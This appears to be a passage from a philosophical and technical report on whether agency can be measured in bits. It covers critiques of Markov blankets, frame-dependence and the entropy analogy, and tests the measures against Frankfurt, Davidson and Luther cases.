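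If the tendon and the sensory nerve were added to the diagram, the hammer would no longer be a direct cause. Bruineberg and colleagues accept this and treat it as the more serious difficulty, because the location of the blanket then depends on how detailed the diagram is. There is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. They therefore distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries. Moving from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets requires philosophical assumptions beyond the mathematics.

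In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) also find a mathematical problem. Some of Friston's papers define the blanket by direct influence, so that inside and outside affect each other only through it. Others define it by independence, so that inside and outside share no information once the blanket's present state is known. They prove with counterexamples that neither definition implies the other. For example, two rooms separated by a wall can meet the first definition but not the second. Heat passes between them only through the wall, but the wall's present temperature may not reveal how much heat it passed on earlier, so the temperatures of the rooms can still be related.

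Biehl and colleagues also show that Friston's original theorem is false as stated, even for systems that meet both definitions. The theorem would make the inside of such a system appear to infer what is outside. Some later papers add an assumption which, oddly, implies that the sensory states no longer affect the inside directly. Biehl and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the whole theory, and they note that their objections don't apply to models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

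In their reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) accept some of the observations but deny that any underm​ines the principle. They write that it applies only to systems that meet both definitions, and in particular to blankets that arise because the inside and the outside don't influence each other directly. They concede that early papers didn't say so. They also say that a thing is "defined stipulatively" by its blanket. This answers the counterexamples but makes the theory less useful for finding agents. The theory shows what follows if a system has the right kind of boundary, but someone must still establish that a bacterium has one.

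*One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds to critics who argue that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. It reports that as systems gain more variables, the probability of finding a blanket between parts of them approaches 1. These are "soft" blankets, which may leak, and a blanket index measures how far each is from a perfect blanket. The result helps the theory cover more systems, but if almost every large system contains soft blankets, finding one is very weak evidence of an agent.

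Others dispute how Bruineberg and colleagues frame the issue. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) places interpretations of a Markov blanket on a continuum instead of dividing them into two kinds. *There is no “inference within a model”* is more sceptical than Bruineberg and colleagues, and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the body.

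Yon and Corlett, in a commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, suggest that an agent may draw the boundary itself. People and other animals might learn what they control by acting and watching what changes, and so build a model of where they end and the world begins. There is some evidence that people feel more in control when they believe that acting differently would have changed the result. Such a boundary wouldn't depend on an outside observer, but it could still be wrong. People with psychosis sometimes claim to control events that they can't affect, or deny having performed their own actions. The proposal also gives no boundary for systems that don't model themselves, which may be most of the systems whose agency people want to measure in bits.

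### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that the search for a boundary free of choices is a mistake. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they rearrange the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four. For each, they argue that nobody can apply it without making some prior commitment:

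1. **An agent is an individual.** There are usually several plausible places to draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program might include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers.
2. **An agent is the source of its actions.** A bird that flaps its wings is, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not. But Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal diagrams, state that the result depends on which variables the diagram contains.
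3. **An agent has a goal.** But trivial goals fit any behaviour. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees might want 20 degrees, and a rock might want to convince everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
4. **An agent adapts.** A fixed rule that assigns actions to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

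A reference frame consists of all four commitments. Since a system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of its agency is relative to a frame. They argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

The example of the die with its generator inside or outside supports the claim about individuals, and the hammer example supports the claim about sources of action. The claim about goals is less secure. Abel and colleagues point out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, but such a reward doesn't predict anything, and MEG gives it a score of 0. They also acknowledge that interventions can help identify a reward. The claim about adaptation may show only that the word "adaptation" is ambiguous. The regulator changes its action but keeps its rule, and everyone can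 agree on both facts before deciding which to call adaptation.

A test for agency can require a frame without its verdict varying with the frame. Measuring a mountain's height requires a reference level, for example, but Mont Blanc is higher than Ben Nevis whatever level one picks. Abel and colleagues make a good case that a frame is necessary. The verdict varies only if two defensible frames disagree about the same system, and their claim about causal variables is only that this happens in some cases. A rock might get the same verdict in every defensible frame, and so might a hunting wolf. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that predictive power could guide the choice, as it does in Dennett's intentional stance.

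### The comparison with thermodynamic entropy

Physicists have long used thermodynamic entropy, which depends on how they choose to describe a system. The entropy of a gas reflects how many arrangements of its molecules are compatible with a few measured properties, such as volume and temperature, so it depends on which properties are included. Suppose a partition divides a box into halves that contain equal numbers of molecules of two very similar gases, at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the partition leaves the entropy unchanged for a chemist who can't tell the gases apart, but raises it by one bit per molecule for a chemist who can, because the gases mix. Both calculations are correct, and entropy is still useful even though it depends on the description.

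Defenders of agency measures can say the same about their scores, since a score relative to stated variables, resolution, period and probabilities is still a fact that anyone can check. Some dependence on the description is also harmless. In classical physics, entropy depends on how finely one divides the possible positions and speeds of the molecules. But halving every division adds the same amount to all entropies of a given gas, so the differences between them do not change. Likewise, giving all five systems the finer lever raises each one's potential empowerment by 1 bit and leaves their order unchanged.

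The choice of boundary can change how two systems compare, rather than just adding the same constant to both scores. If the die's generator is inside the boundary, the die has no plasticity and the regulator has 2 bits. If the generator is outside, the two have equal plasticity.

An apparent violation of the second law of thermodynamics can also show that a description lacks a variable. The chemist who can tell the two gases apart could let them mix through membranes that each admit only one of them, and so turn heat from the surroundings into work. To the other chemist, whose description does not distinguish them, the gas would seem to be in the same state before and after. Heat would then seem to have become work with no other change, which the second law forbids.

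Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can show that a boundary around an agent is wrong, at least in simple cases. Suppose a hidden helper turns the dial to 0 in every round while an observer watches only the stopped machine. The observer sees 2 bits of entropy disappear, although the machine has no information about X and no blind turn can remove any entropy. Under the theorem, the machine could not do this alone, so the observer can infer that something outside the chosen boundary is involved. Most measures of agency have no such check. If someone places the die's generator outside the boundary, every formula still gives a consistent answer, and no experiment shows the choice to be wrong.

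The comparison with thermodynamics is weakest in the choice of variables. Spector and Graham (2022) argue that free energy is powerful in thermodynamics because a few large-scale variables can characterise a system while the underlying details behave as if they were random. They object that Friston's principle identifies neither the large-scale variables nor the details. The same objection applies to measures of agency in general. Volume and temperature proved useful because they predicted how much work an engine could do, and people could agree on them without first agreeing on what entropy is. Choosing the variables for a measure of agency can require deciding whether a random generator, a stick or a supply of spare parts belongs to the agent, which is often the question people hoped to answer with the measure.

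## Intentions, reasons and the lack of alternatives

A clear account of action might help decide whether a random generator or a stick belongs to an agent. Philosophers have several such accounts, and most don't involve probabilities. In the standard view, an action is something a person does intentionally or for a reason. Philosophers test their theories on short invented cases, and the same cases can test measures of agency.

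### Acting for a reason

Elizabeth Anscombe characterised intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* retells her example of a man who moves his arms up and down to operate a pump, and operates the pump to send poisoned water to a house, because he wants to kill the people who live there. He acts intentionally under each of these descriptions. If his movements also scare a squirrel that he hasn't noticed, he doesn't scare it intentionally, although the movements are the same.

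If the squirrel is frightened exactly when the water flows, "squirrel frightened" and "water flowing" are equivalent, so goal-directedness is the same for both goals. As with the mouse and the cheese, an experimenter would have to change the situation to tell the goals apart, in this case by removing the squirrel.

Donald Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it also causes it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He may also want a bottle of cream soda, which he could get at the same shop. Either wish would justify the trip, but only the wish for a haircut explains it, because that wish caused him to go.

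Four cases from this literature pose problems for measures of agency in bits. The scores below were calculated for this report. Each case is a choice between two options in a situation X with two equally likely values, so no score can exceed 1 bit.

### A choice with no alternative

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. People appeal to this principle when they excuse themselves by saying "I had no choice" (*Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020).

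In Frankfurt's story, Black wants Jones to do something and waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones will decide against it, Black will force him to do it, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never steps in. Jones had no alternative, yet Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because the lack of an alternative played no part in what he did.

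Frankfurt writes about responsibility, but someone who is responsible for an action has presumably performed it. A measure of agency should therefore give Jones the same score whether or not Black is waiting. Suppose that Jones's reasons favour each option in half of all rounds, that he always follows them, and that Black always happens to want the option they favour. Jones's actual plasticity is 1 bit with or without Black, because it depends only on what happens. His potential empowerment is 1 bit without Black but 0 with him, because every decision Jones could make in a given round would lead to the same act. His goal-directedness also falls from 1 bit to 0, because a system scores 0 for any goal it can't influence.

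An experimenter can correct these scores by preventing Black from intervening and then varying Jones's decision, which brings the capacity back to 1 bit. But the experimenter has to know that Black is there.

Some philosophers argue that Jones does have an alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign. This "flicker of freedom" can restore the missing bit, because empowerment depends on what a system later senses. Jones would notice a threat, so his two possible decisions would lead to different experiences. However, the flicker then counts as much as a free choice between the two acts, even though the sign Frankfurt suggests is only a twitch of the face.

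*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* goes further and calls Frankfurt's argument bad. Even if it is, a score of 0 is hard to defend. It is the right measure of Jones's options only if he has no alternative, and even then it is a poor measure of his agency.

Frankfurt also describes two men who are even harder to tell apart. Each decides to do something and is then threatened with something terrible unless he does it. One panics, forgets his decision and obeys the threat. The other would have given in to the threat, but acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt holds only the second man responsible. Presumably, either man would act if he had decided to, been threatened, or both, and otherwise wouldn't. Any measure based only on decisions, threats and acts therefore gives them the same score, even if an experimenter can set the decisions and threats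 at will. The men differ in the steps between, such as whether each still remembers his decision when he acts.

### A character that leaves no choice

When the authorities told Martin Luther to take back his writings in 1521, he supposedly answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett asks us to suppose that this was literally true, because Luther's character and motives ruled out anything else. According to the lecture outline *Metaphysics Novy SP08*, Dennett's point is that Luther was taking full responsibility for his act, not disowning responsibility.

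If X includes Luther's character, H(A|X) is 0, as it was for the woman whose honesty made her return the wallet. Actual empowerment is 0 for the same reason.

Other measures do better, but only over more than one occasion. Suppose the authorities make many demands, his conscience permits half of them, and he complies with exactly those. His plasticity is then 1 bit, and so is his goal-directedness toward obeying his conscience. His potential empowerment is also 1 bit, because complying and refusing have different consequences. The empowerment score counts recanting as an option, although he said he couldn't do it.

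As with the clock, Luther's score on the autonomy measure depends on the observer. It is 1 bit for someone who knows only that half of all people in his position would give in, and 0 bits for someone who knows his character.

The outline also reports that Dennett distinguishes two meanings of "could not have done otherwise". In the metaphysical sense, the person would have done the same thing under exactly the same conditions. In the other sense, which he calls local fatalism, nothing the person decided would have changed the result. Dennett thinks only local fatalism matters for ordinary praise and blame. His view is a reason to prefer capacity, which is 0 in cases of local fatalism, to H(A|X), which is 0 in the metaphysical case. But Jones still seems responsible, even though his is a case of local fatalism.

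### A wish that comes true by accident

Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, and the other man falls. The climber's wish and belief caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't loosen his grip intentionally.

Compare him with a climber who lets go on purpose. Suppose each has the wish on half of his climbs, and his grip loosens on exactly those climbs. If the wish counts as part of the situation, each has a plasticity of 1 bit. Each also has a goal-directedness of 1 bit for the goal of getting his wish, and a goal revelation of 1 bit, because his wish can be inferred from the result. No measure based only on wishes, grips and falls can distinguish the two climbers.

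The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, that an intentional movement must be sensitive to changing conditions. The nervous climber's hands would have moved the same way if the rope had been stickier. Suppose opening the hand releases a smooth rope but a sticky one has to be shaken off, and both ropes are equally common. When the deliberate climber has the wish, he makes whichever movement works, so he has 1 bit of plasticity and 1 bit of goal-directedness. The nervous climber always opens his hand, which works half the time, so he scores 0 on both. The measures therefore distinguish the two climbers if the situation varies in the right way.

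Sensitivity still isn't sufficient. If a bystander could read the climber's wishes and move his hands for him, adjusting the movement to the rope, the climber would again score 1 bit without doing anything. Frankfurt later proposed that the agent must guide the movement while it is happening. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the intuition that control identifies agency. That is encouraging for anyone who measures control in bits, but they still have to establish whether the control is the climber's or the bystander's.

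Davidson's other example is a man who shoots at an enemy and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. If the enemy would otherwise have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of dying that day, the death counts as 10 bits of optimisation, the same as if the bullet had hit him. An average over many attempts would show that the shooter succeeded by luck, because a missed shot would rarely cause a fatal stampede.

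### Doing nothing on purpose

A lecturer stays away from his department's holiday party to protest against salary cuts. Another misses her class because her alarm didn't go off. Both fail to do something, but only the protester's omission is intentional. His protest can't be whatever he does instead, because he could stay away by sleeping through the party.

Intentional omissions are a problem for theories that define an action as a bodily movement with the right mental cause. One answer is that an intention can also explain why something doesn't happen. Carolina Sartorio objects that the best explanation may be the absence of an intention. For example, someone may fail to help a friend move house because they never formed an intention to help.

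Absences don't cause the same difficulty for Shannon's quantities. "Attends" and "stays away" are two values of a variable, and either can carry information. If there are cuts in half of all years and the protester stays away in exactly those years, his plasticity is 1 bit. He also has 1 bit of goal-directedness for the goal of attending only when there is nothing to protest about. But if he boycotted the party every year on principle, his plasticity would be 0, like that of the stopped machine.

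These measures also attribute agency to the lecturer who overslept. If her alarm fails on half of all days, her absence carries 1 bit of information about the alarm, and the goal of teaching only when the alarm works predicts her behavior perfectly. Waking both her and the protester would distinguish them, because she would go to class and he would still stay away from the party.

Maria Alvarez argues that omissions can show agency because the power to act is a power either to do something or not to do it. Potential empowerment fits this idea well because it counts unused options, but it counts far too many of them. For example, most people could be writing a poem at this moment, but few are deliberately refraining from it.

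The table gives the scores for the simplest version of each case, before anyone varies the rope or wakes the sleeper.

| Case | Entropy of the act, given X | Potential empowerment | Actual plasticity | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones without Black | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jones with Black waiting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Luther | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deliberate climber | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nervous climber | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
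| Protesting lecturer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lecturer who oversleeps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the four measures, only plasticity assigns agency to every intentional agent in the table, but it assigns the same agency to the nervous climber and the sleeper.

### Five dimensions of intentional action

A combination of measures might succeed where each one fails. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, propose five, which they base on neuroscientific models of intention. They want to recognise intentional action in humans, animals and machines from observable data alone, so they replace Anscombe's question "why?" with "how?". With E as the events around an agent and A as its action, their dimensions are:

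- **Conflict**, H(A|E), should be high, because an intentional action is one of several competing responses.
- **Control** is the agent's resistance to distractions. It adds up log₂ [p(a)/p(a|e)] over all the events e that made the actual action a less likely.
- **Memory**, the mutual information between past actions and the next one, should be high.
- **Endogeny** requires that no single event says much about the next action once the previous action is known.
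- **Complexity** is the information that events give about the action only in combination. It should be high, because intentions respond to whole situations.

Suppose a woman walks straight to work on nine mornings out of ten, but only half the time when there is a 20-dollar bill on the ground. When she ignores the bill, she scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, for control.

Pandžić and colleagues say that none of the five scores is enough by itself, giving the example of an agent who throws a die to choose an action. They define intentional action as a region in the space of all five scores, but they don't specify its borders. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the account, but they predict that an agent that plans with a model of its world will score higher on memory, endogeny and complexity than one that learns without a model.

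Some of the formulas don't match their descriptions. Pandžić and colleagues expect a random agent to have low endogeny, but no event predicts its actions, so it meets their condition for endogeny perfectly. Mistakes can also raise the control score. In the four-state world, the half-random regulator makes any given turn with probability 1/4 overall, but a wrong turn has a probability of only 1/8 once X is known. Each wrong turn therefore adds 1 bit to its control score, as if the regulator had resisted a temptation to turn correctly.

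The account handles Frankfurt's case well. Because it uses only observed actions and events, Jones gets the same scores whether or not Black is present, as long as Black never steps in.

This approach handles Luther badly. If the demands he faces predict his answer, his conflict is 0. If a single feature of each demand predicts it, he has no endogeny either, and his answer looks like a reflex. He would also get no credit for control if he never gave in to threats, because a threat that never changes his behaviour never makes refusal less likely. A more hesitant man who sometimes gave in would get credit for control whenever he resisted. Even if Luther responded to a complex pattern of considerations, his conflict and complexity couldn't both be high. If they are calculated from the same events, their sum can't exceed H(A), which is at most 1 bit for a choice between two options.

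The climber and the lecturers are intermediate cases. Pandžić and colleagues treat an action as something an agent selects rather than carries out, so staying away can count as an action. But the protester and the sleeper each respond to a single event, and can have the same five scores. The two climbers also have the same scores if their records match. More varied records might distinguish them, for example if the deliberate climber considered the rope, the weather and his footing together. The account already handles one of the four cases, and might handle two more with the right data.

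### Agency as a profile

Pandžić and colleagues use five scores to reach a single judgement about whether an action is intentional. Others propose keeping the scores separate. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) argue that a whole organism can cause things, rather than only its parts or its surroundings, and they set out eight criteria for this. The system must stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings, persist over time, generate activity from within, and be so integrated that no part alone determines what it does. Physics at the lowest level must leave some room for chance. Many different arrangements of the system's parts must be able to produce the patterns that drive it. These patterns must get their meaning from the system's history, and that meaning must concern the system as a whole.

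Of the eight criteria, the one about history is closest to Anscombe's "Why?". A food chemical triggers a bacterium's movement, but the bacterium is built to respond this way because swimming towards food kept its ancestors alive. Potter and Mitchell regard this as a simple case of acting for a reason, which doesn't have to be conscious.

They treat all eight criteria as matters of degree and expect different systems to have different "agency profiles". They conclude that no single parameter can quantify agency, but suggest that existing measures could quantify some of the criteria. For example, measures of autonomy could quantify activity from within, and integrated information could quantify integration. They don't suggest a measure for history or meaning.

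Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also picture each agent as a point in a space whose many dimensions include representing the world, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robotic vacuum cleaner both score low on these dimensions, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that they are agents.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency: degrees of freedom, influence, four aspects of adaptation (speed, effectiveness, robustness, and how readily the agent takes up new goals), coherence and self-preservation. They add two more, separation from the environment and information about it. Adaptation is the most important because they use it to define acting for a reason. For example, a gardener waters the grass to make it green if he would stop once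 the grass no longer needed watering. This resembles the test that the nervous climber failed by repeating the same movement when it no longer worked.

A human ranks above a fish in agency, and a fish ranks above a thermostat. A human and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can't be ranked so simply, because AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

One system ranks above another in a profile only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In a profile of plasticity and goal-directedness for Y = 0 in the four-state world, the regulator scores 2 bits on both, so it ranks above the other four systems. The mis-set regulator has more plasticity than the half-random regulator, 2 bits against 0.451, but slightly less goal-directedness, 0.415 against 0.451, so neither ranks above the other. Adding weighted scores would force a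 ranking, but the half-random regulator would come out ahead only if goal-directedness counted more than about 43 times as much as plasticity, and the formulas don't determine the right weight.

Adding dimensions makes clear rankings rarer. If two systems were equally likely to score higher on each of eight independent dimensions, one would beat the other on all eight in only 1 of 128 comparisons on average. Real dimensions often rise together, as they do from thermostats to fish to people, so many systems can still be ranked. But adding a poorly chosen dimension can undo a sound ranking. For example, if the profile also included H(A|X), the regulator would no longer rank above the die.

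### Explication

Defenders of a single measure can reply that none of these cases is decisive, because they never promised to capture everything people mean by "agency". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of project explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, but it may depart from ordinary use if it is exact, reasonably simple and fruitful, meaning that it leads to many general laws. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, because the remaining animals have much more in common.

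This is the best general reply to counterexamples, and it resembles Shannon's view that the real justification for his definition of entropy lay in its implications. Pointing out that a measure gives Jones a 0 is therefore not enough to refute it. A defender could reply that Jones, like the whale, is an unusual case that a better concept leaves out.

The reply works better for Jones than for Luther. People rarely meet anyone like Black, so giving up a common judgement about Jones matters little. Luther's case is much more ordinary, since people often act in character and feel that they couldn't have done anything else. A concept of agency that excluded such actions would leave out typical cases, whereas no longer counting whales as fish removed only an unusual one.

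A measure also has to be fruitful. Empowerment can keep a robot from getting stuck, and entropy removal leads to a theorem about how much information a controller needs. Both results are fruitful, but they would be just as useful if the quantities were called "options" and "regulation". To support the name "agency", a measure would have to yield laws that hold for agents as such, whether bacteria, robots or people.

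Carnap's approach doesn't require a single replacement for each everyday word, either. He held that "probability" covered two concepts, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis and how often something happens in the long run, and that each deserved its own exact definition. Someone who follows him could keep capacity, plasticity and goal-directedness as separate concepts without deciding which of them is agency.
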